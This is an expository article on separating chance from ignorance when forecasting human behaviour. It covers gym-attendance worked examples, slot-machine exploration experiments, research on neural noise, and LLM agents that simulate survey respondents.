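# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in forecasting what a person will do

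## What makes a person's behaviour unpredictable to a given forecaster

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly divide a forecaster's uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is what the forecaster treats as chance, seeing no way to reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is what more data, better measurement or a better model would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a coin toss as an example of the first and the meaning of a Swahili word as an example of the second. Someone who has no idea whether "kichwa" means head or tail is just as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but only the first person can look up the answer.

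The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty goes back to the beginnings of probability theory and still shows in ordinary speech. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, report that English speakers tend to say "I am 90% sure" about gaps in their knowledge and "I think there's a 90% chance" about events they regard as random. They also describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, who asked children aged four to six to catch an orange or green block that would come through one of two coloured doors. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put out one tray and guessed. The children knew the same amount about the colour in both cases, so the sense that something is "still open" is a poor guide to how much anyone could find out about it.

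The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hard to apply to human behaviour. A person who faces the same choice twice may choose differently, and any model of her leaves some variation in her behaviour unexplained. This residual variation may be partly chance and partly the effect of things nobody recorded, such as a bad night or a quarrel at breakfast. The forecaster, whether human or machine, is always a bounded predictor, with limited information, data, time and computing power. Is the residual variation irreducible, or has the forecaster only failed to model it? If causes such as mood or fatigue lie behind it, when does modelling them take more resources than the improvement in the forecast justifies?

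In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an article on the safety of engineered structures, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The label depends on the modeller's situation, so it can change when the modeller gets a new instrument.

### A gym member who sometimes cancels

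Suppose a gym member books a place every day and is tired one day in five. She cancels 70% of the time when she is tired and 20% of the time otherwise, so her overall cancellation rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30.

Forecasters call the facts they have about the person and the situation features. A gym that has only her attendance record has no feature that separates one day from another, and the best it can do is to forecast 30% every morning. The usual grade for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if she cancels and 0 if she comes. Lower is better. If the true rate is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

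p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by shading the forecast up or down, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. At 30% the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A receptionist who announces every morning that she will certainly come is right on 70% of days and scores 0.30.

If the gym learns each morning whether she is tired, it forecasts 70% on tired days, for an expected score of 0.21, and 20% on other days, for 0.16. She is tired one day in five, so the average over all days is 0.17, down from 0.21 with the flat 30% forecast. Tiredness therefore accounts for 0.04 of what had looked like chance. R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model predicts, is 0.04 out of 0.21, or about 0.19. Four fifths of the gain comes from the tired days, because the flat 30% was furthest from the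 true probability on those days.

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, the 0.04 is aleatory for a gym that cannot find out how tired the member is and epistemic for a gym that can ask her through its booking app, even though she and her habits are the same in both cases.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Calling the remaining 0.17 "irreducible" is ambiguous. People use the word for physical chance, for the uncertainty that remains given a set of features, and for what a particular forecaster cannot work out, and the remedies differ.

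Physical chance means that nothing in the state of the world settles the outcome beforehand, as with radioactive decay on the usual reading of quantum mechanics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) objects that the aleatoric category mixes this "fundamental irreducibility built into the underlying theory" with practical irreducibility relative to a chosen model. Quantum events could conceivably lead to a cancelled gym class, since chaotic systems magnify microscopic differences. Attendance records could never show this, because variation from a quantum source looks the same in them as variation from an unrecorded headache. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know where the limit to prediction lies.

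The features do not fully determine the outcome if people or days that look identical to the forecaster turn out differently. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, describe three ways this can happen, all of which apply to the gym. Something may happen after the forecast, as when the gym makes its forecast at eight in the morning and a train breaks down at five that afternoon. The forecaster may have failed to record something it could have recorded, such as tiredness. Or the record may be too coarse, because the app accepts only "tired" or "not tired" but whether the member cancels depends on how tired they are. Economists' random utility models of choice represent all three with a random term for whatever the analyst has not observed.

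Finally, the features may contain all the information needed, but the forecaster may lack the records, time or computing power to use it. This can happen to a gym that learned about tiredness only last week, or to one that has ten years of records but uses a method too crude to capture the pattern in them.

### Splitting the error

For forecasts graded by squared error, algebra separates what the features leave open from what the forecaster has failed to learn. Write Y for the outcome, X for the features and f(X) for a forecast that the forecaster learned from other days. The best forecast from X is the average outcome among all days with the same features, E[Y | X]. Any miss is then the sum of two steps, one from the outcome to that average and one from the average to the forecast:

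Y − f(X) = (Y − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − f(X)).

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. Among days with the same features the second step is a constant, while the first averages to zero by the definition of an average, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Lundberg and colleagues call the term E[Var(Y | X)] irreducible error and the other term learning error. Irreducible error in this sense is the error that remains in the best possible forecast from the given features. For the gym, it is 0.21 without knowledge of tiredness and 0.17 with it. It can change if the outcome or the features change, but more records or a better algorithm affect only learning error.

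So far both gyms have known the member's true rates. Suppose instead that they must estimate them from five days of records, one tired and four not. The gym that ignores tiredness pools all five days into one rate. Its learning error averages 0.034, which added to 0.21 gives a total of 0.244. The gym that records tiredness has to estimate the tired-day rate from a single day, so it forecasts either 0% or 100% for every later tired day. Its learning error averages 0.074, which added to 0.17 also gives 0.244. With five days of data, then, recording tiredness doesn't reduce the average error. With fifty days in the same proportions, the totals are about 0.213 without tiredness and 0.177 with it, so recording tiredness reduces the error by nearly the full 0.04 that it would if the true rates were known.

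Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the general rule that describing cases with more features lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. A gym that also noted the weekday would divide its records into fourteen groups instead of two. A bounded predictor with a short record can predict more accurately by leaving out a real cause.

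More records of the same kind do not remove every kind of learning error. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on forecasts of whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They trained 59,400 models at each of several sample sizes, varying the statistical method, how the predictors were measured and which hospital supplied the patients, and applied every model to the same 100 women. With 10,000 training cases and everything else held constant, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for one woman spanned 0.04 on average. When the other choices also varied, they spanned 0.39. Yet the models were about equally good at telling malignant from benign tumours across the whole group. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. Their study concerned diagnosis rather than behaviour, and much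 of the training data was synthetic, but the same problem would arise for a gym forecasting whether a member will cancel today. Her probability of cancelling describes the group of days in which the forecaster has chosen to place today.

### When the forecaster cannot find the rule

A forecaster's own limits can make a person who follows a hidden rule unpredictable. Imagine a second member who also cancels on 30% of days. Every morning she enters the date and a private four-digit number into a scrambling program on her phone, and she stays at home if the result ends in 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the gym knows the date and the program. Given those, her behaviour is settled, and the irreducible error is zero. The receptionist with a tally sheet still forecasts 30% and scores 0.21 for as long as the woman remains a member.

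Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for such cases. Their starting point is Shannon's entropy, which expresses uncertainty as average surprise, where the surprise at an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it. (In base 2 the unit is the bit, and an event forecast at 50% carries one bit of surprise.) Shannon's measure presupposes a forecaster who can use any model whatever. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of models that this forecaster is able to use, and define the predictive entropy of Y given X relative to V as the lowest average surprise that any model f in the family achieves:

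H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)],

where f[X](Y) is the probability that model f, on seeing X, gives to the outcome that occurs. They add the technical condition that the family must always allow the forecaster to ignore X. If V contains every possible model, the definition gives back Shannon's entropy. Enlarging the family can never raise the result.

The second member's predictive entropy is 0.88 bits for the receptionist, whose family of forecasts contains only flat rates. For a computer that can try all 10,000 private numbers, the entropy falls to zero after thirty days. A wrong number agrees with the member's behaviour on any one day with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so by then the expected count of wrong numbers that still fit is below 0.001. If the member lengthened her private number to forty digits, a year of records would still be enough to identify it in principle,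 but no existing computer could run the search, provided the program has no weakness that allows a shortcut.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, the coded text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, and no processing can add to it. But decoding does create usable information when information is measured relative to what a reader can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea by setting a limit on computing time and measuring separately the structure a forecaster can extract within that limit and the part that remains random to it.

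If a gym member comes every other Tuesday, a model with only one rate for each weekday gives her a 50% chance of coming on any Tuesday, for a Brier score of 0.25. A model that also uses her attendance the week before predicts her Tuesdays perfectly.

Researchers disagree about how to label this sort of error. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, collects the rival definitions. Some researchers call the error of the best model in the chosen class aleatoric, because no amount of data would help that class. Others call it epistemic, because a richer class would remove it. In Lundberg and colleagues' split, it belongs to learning error. That classification seems more useful because it directs attention to the method rather than to the member.

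### What a better forecast is worth

Whether the gym should ask about tiredness depends on what it does with the forecast. Suppose it can release her place to someone on the waiting list. Releasing the place gains 10 if she cancels and loses 10 if she turns up, while holding it gains or loses nothing in either case.

With a flat forecast of 30%, releasing the place yields 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, so the gym always holds it. If the gym knows that today is a tired day, releasing the place yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 on average. One day in five is a tired day, so this knowledge is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 a day. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the average improvement in a forecaster's decisions from knowing one more fact. Knowing whether she will come would be worth 3.00 a day. The gym is better off not finding out whether she is tired if doing so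 takes staff time or patience from the member worth more than 0.80 a day.

If the loss from wrongly releasing her place rises to 30, perhaps because she would leave for a competitor, releasing it yields 7 − 9 = −2 even on a tired day. The gym therefore never releases the place, and the better forecast is worth nothing. In general, the gym should release the place when the probability that she cancels exceeds L / (10 + L), where L is the loss from wrongly releasing it.

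| Loss if she comes | Release above | Without knowledge of tiredness | With it | Worth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | release every day | release every day | 0 |
| 4 | 29% | release every day | release on tired days | 0.96 |
| 10 | 50% | never release | release on tired days | 0.80 |
| 20 | 67% | never release | release on tired days | 0.20 |
| 30 | 75% | never release | never release | 0 |

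The Brier score improves by 0.04 in every row, but the improvement is useful only where the forecast moves across the threshold for action.

Measurement error can make a question worthless even where the threshold is favourable. Suppose the app's question about tiredness gets the right answer four times in five, both on days when she is tired and on days when she isn't. She isn't tired on most days, so half of the "tired" answers are false, and she cancels on only 45% of the days when the app records one. At a loss of 10 the threshold is 50%, so the gym never releases her place and the question is worth nothing to it, even though the Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.20.

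### The dispute over the two labels

Some people think all such uncertainty is ignorance. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Such an intellect could predict a coin toss from mechanics and the gym member's cancellations from physiology. On this view, anyone who calls variation irreducible has just stopped looking for its causes. Quantum mechanics is the standard objection, although some interpretations of it are deterministic too. A more practical objection is that no forecaster has, or could have, Laplace's measurements. The view may well be right about coins, and it is a useful caution against lazy use of the word "random", but it is little help to the gym, which needs to know which part of its error it could remove by asking a question.

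A second group accepts that the boundary depends on the model but still finds the labels useful. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world", and adds a further kind of uncertainty, about whether the forecaster's categories are adequate. The gym, for example, has no category for a member who arrives and leaves after ten minutes. Earthquake engineers routinely work with a movable boundary. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, observe that simple models of ground shaking have larger aleatory variability and smaller epistemic uncertainty than complex ones, much as the gym's flat rate does compared with its tiredness model. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic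 uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find that practising engineers still often mix the two in their calculations, and recommend identifying the quantities that most affect the answer and collecting data on those.

A stronger reason for keeping the two apart, which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress, is that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose the gym knows that a member cancels 30% of the time and that her days are independent. Over 100 days it should expect 30 cancellations, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Now suppose it has a new member and thinks a rate of 20% and a rate of 40% equally likely. The forecast for any single day is still 30%, and the expected Brier score for that day is also the same. But the standard deviation over 100 days is about 11, because the gym's error about her rate is the same every day and does not average out.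 Anyone who plans staffing by the season needs to know which case applies.

Reducibility also depends on the kind of data available. Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that goes away "given enough data", but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some gaps in knowledge remain however much data the usual source provides, though a single observation from another source can close them. It proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into two kinds, according to whether more data from the usual source would reduce it. The gym member's tiredness is a gap that needs another source. Ten more years of attendance records would not change the 0.04, but a few weeks of asking her how tired she is would remove most of it.

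The third party thinks that two terms are too few for all the meanings researchers have given them. An example from the ICLR post can be adapted to a gym forecaster who has concluded that a new member will either always come or never come, but does not know which. Researchers define epistemic uncertainty both as the disagreement among the models the forecaster still considers possible, which is at its maximum here, and as the number of those models, which is close to its minimum. The post also cites a test by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods meant to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The two sets of estimates ranked cases almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so those methods largely failed to separate the two kinds.

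Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the most developed case for an alternative to the aleatoric-epistemic distinction. They show that researchers use "aleatoric" for three quantities that can differ widely: the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, the spread in the data themselves, and the model's current estimate of its own noise. They instead define uncertainty as the loss a forecaster expects from the best action available under present beliefs. This is the variance when the action is to state a number and the loss is squared error, and Shannon entropy when the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The reducible part is the amount by which the expected loss would fall with unlimited new data, and it has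 a definite size only once the forecaster has specified the loss, the method of learning and the policy for gathering data. Since nobody has unlimited data, they advise estimating how far the expected loss would fall with a realistic amount of new data, which in the standard case is the value of information.

In the gym example, the loss is 10 if the gym holds a place for someone who cancels, and 10 if it releases the place and she comes. The expected loss is 3.00 a day if the gym does not know whether she is tired, and 2.20 if it does. If the loss for wrongly releasing a place is 30 instead, the expected loss is 3.00 whether or not the gym asks about tiredness. By this measure, asking then reduces no uncertainty, although it improves the Brier score by the same amount as before.

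This looks like the right starting point when there is a decision to make, but the loss is often hard to specify, as Bickford Smith and colleagues partly concede. A forecaster who serves several users, or a researcher who wants to know why people vary, may have no particular loss in mind and will fall back on a general score such as Brier's. The argument is compatible with the pragmatic labels in their modest form, where "aleatory" means only that this modeller, with these features, sees nothing further to try. But it counts against reading such a label, or a number that a model outputs under that name, as a finding about the person.

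## Whether exploratory choices between slot machines are random

Psychologists' standard measure of how unpredictably a person chooses is called decision noise, and they calculate it from the choices that their model of the person fails to predict. In everyday behaviour, it is hard to tell whether decision noise reflects randomness in the person or only flaws in the model. It is easier to tell in a laboratory game with two slot machines, because the experimenter controls what players learn about the machines and can give them the same choice twice.

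### The Horizon Task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the game, which psychologists call the Horizon Task. A participant plays a long series of games, each with two new slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 8 points. One machine has a mean of 40 or 60, and the other's mean is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. For the first four plays, the participant must choose the machine highlighted on the screen. The participant then chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one, and knows from the start which kind of game it is.

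The number of free choices ahead, called the "horizon", changes the value of trying the less promising machine. In a long game, the player has five more choices in which to use what the try reveals, whereas in a short game the information comes too late to use. Researchers concentrate on the first free choice because players of short and long games then have the same amount of information about the machines and differ only in how many choices remain.

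In some games, players are instructed to play one machine once and the other three times. A player who then favours the machine played only once is exploring on purpose, which psychologists call directed exploration. In other games, players first play each machine twice, so neither would give more information, and the best first free choice is the machine with the higher average so far. People still choose the other machine quite often, and more often in long games. This extra variability is called "random exploration", and Wilson and colleagues concluded that people can control and use it.

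Randomness in people's choices between slot machines is puzzling because, as *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, optimal behaviour in this task is deterministic. The usual explanation is that nobody can play perfectly. A perfect player would have to average over every way the rest of the game might go, a computation that *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* describes as surely beyond any brain. Choosing a little randomly takes much less computation, and it stops the player from settling on a machine because of two lucky payouts.

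### How the noise parameter absorbs what the model omits

The standard model gives the probability that a player takes machine A rather than machine B on the first free choice:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + b) / η)).

Here ΔR is A's average payout so far minus B's. ΔI is +1 if A is the machine seen only once, −1 if B is, and 0 if the player has seen both twice. Researchers estimate α, b and η from the player's choices. α is a bonus, in points, for the less familiar machine, b is a preference for one side of the screen, and η is the decision noise. Suppose a player has no bonus and no preferred side, and A's average payout is 8 points higher than B's. The player takes A 88% of the time if η is 4 and 73% of the time if η is 8. As η grows further, the probability of taking A approaches 50%.

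Now imagine a player who does nothing at random. She adds to ΔR a reaction h to something outside the model, perhaps the order in which the payouts came or an itch in her left hand, and takes A whenever ΔR + h is above zero. If h varies from game to game along the bell-shaped logistic curve with scale s, the share of games in which she takes A is

P(h > −ΔR) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔR / s)).

This is the standard model with η equal to s. A researcher who fits the model to her choices will report decision noise of s, even though the player has none. As long as each situation occurs only once and nobody records h, her choices look exactly like those of someone who uses a random number generator.

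### Playing the same game twice

Repeating the situation is one way to tell the two players apart. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had students play a version of the task in which the same instructed plays, with the same payouts, came up in two games several minutes apart. The students did not know about the repeats. Wang and Wilson analysed 65 of the 80 students, excluding those who did not reliably find the better machine by the end of long games. Including them did not change the main results. On average, each student played about 154 games in 23 minutes, with about 65 repeated pairs.

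If the displayed plays determine the choice, a player will choose the same machine both times. If the player picks the lower-average machine with probability p, independently on each occasion, the two choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 25%, the choices will differ in 37.5% of pairs.

The calculation must allow for some games being easier than others. Suppose a player never picks the lower-average machine in the easy half of her games and tosses a coin in the other half. She picks it a quarter of the time overall, which would imply that her choices differ in 37.5% of pairs if all games were equally hard. But only the hard games produce disagreements, so her choices differ in 25% of pairs. An analyst who used the overall rate would mistake the shortfall for evidence of a hidden rule. Wang and Wilson avoided this by calculating the expected disagreement separately for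 each difference in average payout and each information condition, and then averaging.

In both short and long games, the students contradicted themselves at a rate between the two predictions. They did so too often for the displayed plays to have determined every choice, but not often enough for all the unexplained variation to have been random each time. They contradicted themselves more in long games.

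Wang and Wilson split the noise in the model into a repeatable component, which stays the same when a game is repeated, and a component that takes a new value each time. They estimate that the repeatable component makes up 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. This is probably too low, because when they simulated players with known amounts of each kind of noise, their method recovered only 68% of the repeatable component's standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a rough correction would raise the share to about a quarter.

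This test can detect a rule that no psychologist has thought of. A student who overrates the last payout, or dislikes a machine that once paid 31, will respond the same way the second time, and the agreement will show in the data. But only the displayed plays are the same in both games. The student may be more bored during the second one, may be looking at the other side of the screen, or may have just lost a game by switching. Wang and Wilson mention gaze, fidgeting, scratching one's nose and memories of earlier games, and they accept that all of the remaining 86% could be deterministic, so their figure for randomness is an upper bound.

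Both components were larger in long games, by about the same ratio. Wang and Wilson suggest that players may give the payouts less weight when many choices lie ahead. The model's choice depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, so halving the weight of ΔR has the same effect as doubling everything else, and both components would seem to grow together. Wang and Wilson also cite their earlier work on response times, which traced most of the change to a weaker payout signal relative to noise rather than to hastier decisions. On this account, long games weaken the influence of the payouts, so everything else that affects the choice, random or not, counts for more. This could happen even if the amount of randomness stayed the same.

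### Replacing the model with something more flexible

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) questioned the model instead in *Random Exploration is Random*, a preprint which Wilson also co-authored. The three-parameter formula may be too crude, and the extra "noise" in long games may be a pattern it cannot express. Neural networks can express almost any relation between what a player has seen and what they do. If such a pattern exists, networks should improve forecasts of long games more than of short ones, and the difference in predictability should shrink.

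Luo and colleagues pooled earlier studies with 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 and 169,376 games, split almost evenly between short and long. They trained seven kinds of network on the four instructed plays, the length of the game and the information condition, and tested them on games held back from training. In the main comparison, the networks also received the player's identity. The researchers scored the forecasts with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 − L/L₀, where L is the forecaster's average surprise at the choices and L₀ is the average surprise of a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. The three-parameter model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The three-parameter model typically gave a probability of 58% to the machine the player chose, and the best network gave 65%.

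Luo and colleagues also counted how often the player chose the machine to which the forecaster gave the higher probability. The figures for networks are averages over the different designs.

| Forecaster | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, without the player's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Three-parameter model, a separate fit for each player | 79.9% | 73.7% |
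| Networks, with the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Three-parameter model, first games only | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| Networks, first games only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Networks that carry information over from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Flexibility alone helped very little here, since a three-parameter formula forecasts as well as a network when neither is given the player's identity. Adding identity improved the network's forecasts by 2.8 points in long games and 0.8 in short ones, which suggests that people differ in how they explore and that some of the apparent noise in the pooled forecasts came from those differences. Fitting the three-parameter model to each player separately did not bring the same gain, probably because about 120 games per person are too few for a reliable fit, while a network can use what it has learned from similar players. Even with identity included, a gap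 of 6 points between short and long games remained.

Players might change their approach as they gain experience, so Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each participant's first game. Long games were again harder to predict, by 7.5 points for the networks. This is weaker support than it looks, because if they held back a tenth of the games for testing, as they did elsewhere, the test used about 140 games and the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. The gap was larger for the three-parameter model (11.3 points), which they take as a sign that the networks recovered some structure in long-game choices. But the networks were less accurate than the simple model in both kinds of game. Their gap was smaller because they lost more accuracy on the short games, as one would expect from flexible models with little data.

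The other check let the networks carry information from one game to the next. A learned weight between 0 and 1 set how much of a network's internal state carried over, and training reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.25, depending on the design. The difference between short and long games was still 5.4 points. However, the carried-over state summarised only the instructed plays of earlier games, not what the player then freely chose or won, so the check could not detect a player who stays cautious for a few games after a failed gamble.

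Luo and colleagues add that choices in long games become easier to predict as the game goes on, as expected if people explore less when fewer choices remain. Ordinary learning would also produce this pattern, since someone who has seen nine payouts usually knows which machine is better and chooses it.

### From "unpredicted" to "random"

Luo and colleagues claim in their preprint's title that random exploration is random, and in its abstract that it "truly is substantially random". In the discussion, they write more cautiously that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity", because they had no record of where players looked, how they moved, or how attentive, aroused or bored they were. Their caution is right, and the experiment cannot support a claim as strong as the title's.

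A better model can reduce only the learning error, and the networks are good evidence that little of this error remains when forecasting an average player from four payouts. They cannot show how well a forecaster with an eye tracker would do, and they do not rule out undiscovered rules in the recorded data. For example, a player might follow the simple rule of taking the left machine in every third game, whatever the payouts, but a network that is not given the game number cannot learn this.

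The gap in predictability between short and long games also does not distinguish chance from unrecorded causes. Suppose boredom and gaze fully determine the part of each choice that the payouts leave open, and players give the payouts less weight in long games. Long games will then be harder to predict for any forecaster without a record of boredom and gaze, however much the networks improve. The same gap would appear if players were drawing random numbers. The gap is still evidence that a better algorithm is unlikely to make long games as predictable as short ones.

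New measurements could show whether some of the apparent randomness in these choices has a cause. Luo and colleagues propose tracking eye movements, small body movements on video, pupil size and heart rate. They cite recordings in which spontaneous movements accounted for much of the trial-to-trial variation in neural activity. The most informative experiment would probably combine such measurements with repeated games. If players made the same choice more often when they had looked at the screen in the same way both times, some of Wang and Wilson's 86% would have a cause, and a forecaster who recorded eye movements could use it to predict choices.

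### Neural noise, imprecise inference and wrong strategies

Even if all such measurements left much of the variation in choices unexplained, that variation could arise at different points between seeing the payouts and pressing the key. The traditional explanation is noise in the nervous system, since synapses release their transmitters unreliably and neurons fire irregularly. Luo and colleagues cite a study of monkeys in which neural activity grew more variable during random exploration, while signals of the coming choice in the prefrontal cortex grew weaker. This is consistent with noise at the moment of choice, but equally consistent with the animals' attention having wandered for some definite reason.

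Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that too much of the variability in behavior is attributed to neural noise. In their example, a politician receives two polls a week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate weights them by 0.9 and 0.1, but the politician doesn't know this and takes the plain average. If true support is constant at 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from week to week, and the politician's estimate has one of about 2.6. The extra variation arises without any added noise, because the politician applies a fixed but mistaken rule to polls that vary. Beck and colleagues expect such mistakes to cause most of the variability in complex tasks, where the correct calculation is infeasible. They add that independent noise in single neurons averages out over a large population, whereas the error from wrong weights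 remains however many neurons take part.

The natural way to test this idea is to repeat the same problem. The politician will arrive at the same number if he sees the same two polls again. A stable wrong rule for reading slot machine payouts would likewise give the same result each time, so it belongs to Wang and Wilson's repeatable component and explains perhaps a seventh to a quarter of the noise.

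This conclusion can be challenged, though, because a wrong rule can also magnify noise that is already in the system. Beck and colleagues simulate two detectors that judge the tilt of a slightly grainy striped image, one tuned to the right stripe width and the other to the wrong one. With the same graininess, the badly tuned detector's output has a standard deviation 54 times as large. They attribute more than 98% of its variability to the bad tuning, even though all of it would vanish without noise in the image. If something similar happens in a player's head, a little noise in memory could reverse a choice, and the repeated-games test would count all of the resulting variability as random.

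A third possibility is that people use roughly the right method but carry it out imprecisely. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task designed to separate this imprecision from noise in the senses and in the final choice. Participants watched between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, or "cards", at about three a second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Noise in the final choice enters only once per trial, whereas noise in combining the evidence accumulates with every card. The participants' variability rose almost linearly with the number of cards, which rules out the final choice as the main source.

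Noise in seeing the cards would also accumulate, so Drugowitsch and colleagues measured eyesight separately. Poor vision alone could explain the errors only if people could barely tell apart tilts that differed by 19 to 23 degrees. When participants were asked about the last card only, the threshold was 2.4 degrees. In a model with all three sources of variability, combining the evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

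Drugowitsch and colleagues then showed the same sequences twice, as Wang and Wilson later did with slot machines. About a third of the departure from ideal choices was repeatable. For instance, participants gave too much weight to the most recent cards and to cards close to horizontal or vertical. The other two thirds varied between identical sequences. The researchers also looked for slow drifts by testing whether choices agreed more when repeats were close together than when they were far apart, and found none. That counts against fatigue or gradually fading interest as the main cause of the variation, but does not rule out causes that come and go within seconds. The same comparison would be useful in the slot-machine experiment.

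Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that imprecise inference limits the "ultimate predictability" of human choices. This limit applies to a forecaster who knows the cards, but may not apply to one who could also read the participant's brain activity.

These results do not carry over directly to the Horizon Task. Drugowitsch and colleagues located the noise by varying the number of cards, but a player in the Horizon Task always sees four instructed plays, so noise in learning from the payouts looks the same as noise in making the choice. Luo and colleagues cite Findling and colleagues (2019) for the view that noise in learning can produce apparently random choices in reward tasks too. Wang and Wilson lean towards imprecise inference because the right choice is harder to compute when more choices lie ahead, which would explain why errors are larger in long games. Varying the number of instructed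 plays from two to sixteen would test this explanation. Even then, it would be difficult to say how much of the imprecision is noise and how much comes from a wrong rule magnifying that noise. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends fitting models with every combination of right or wrong strategy and precise or imprecise execution, since a person can fail in both ways at once. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) has since announced work on variability caused by mistaken assumptions rather than neuronal noise.

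## Questionnaire answers that people change when asked again

People are inconsistent in questionnaires as well as in slot-machine games. Someone may say in June that the government spends too much on welfare and in July that it spends about the right amount, although nothing obvious has happened in between. A forecast that matched the first answer would be wrong about the second. Some researchers who use AI to simulate survey respondents allow for this by comparing each forecast's accuracy with how consistently the person repeats their own answers, which in effect treats the person's inconsistency as irreducible uncertainty.

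### Simulated respondents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, graded forecasts of 1,052 American adults in this way. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds, behaviour and attitudes. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make the forecasts, the researchers gave a large language model each person's full interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

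These simulated respondents, or "agents", gave the same answer as the person had in the first round on 68.85% of the survey questions, where random guessing would have matched 27%. The participants themselves repeated their first answer on 81.25%. Park and colleagues divided one by the other:

normalised accuracy = share of answers forecast correctly / share of answers the person repeats.

The result was 0.85. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a preprint on AI imitations of particular people, stresses that the 0.85 is a normalised figure, not a raw rate of agreement. It adds that the test covers recorded answers and tasks, so it does not show whether such an agent could pass for the person in conversation or stay accurate over time.

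In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Using only the interview, the new model got 69.4% of the answers right, barely more than before, though the researchers had also removed 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three percentage points. A lack of information about the person therefore seems to have limited the earlier forecasts more than the model's reasoning did. But more information of the same kind soon adds little, since a random fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1% accuracy.

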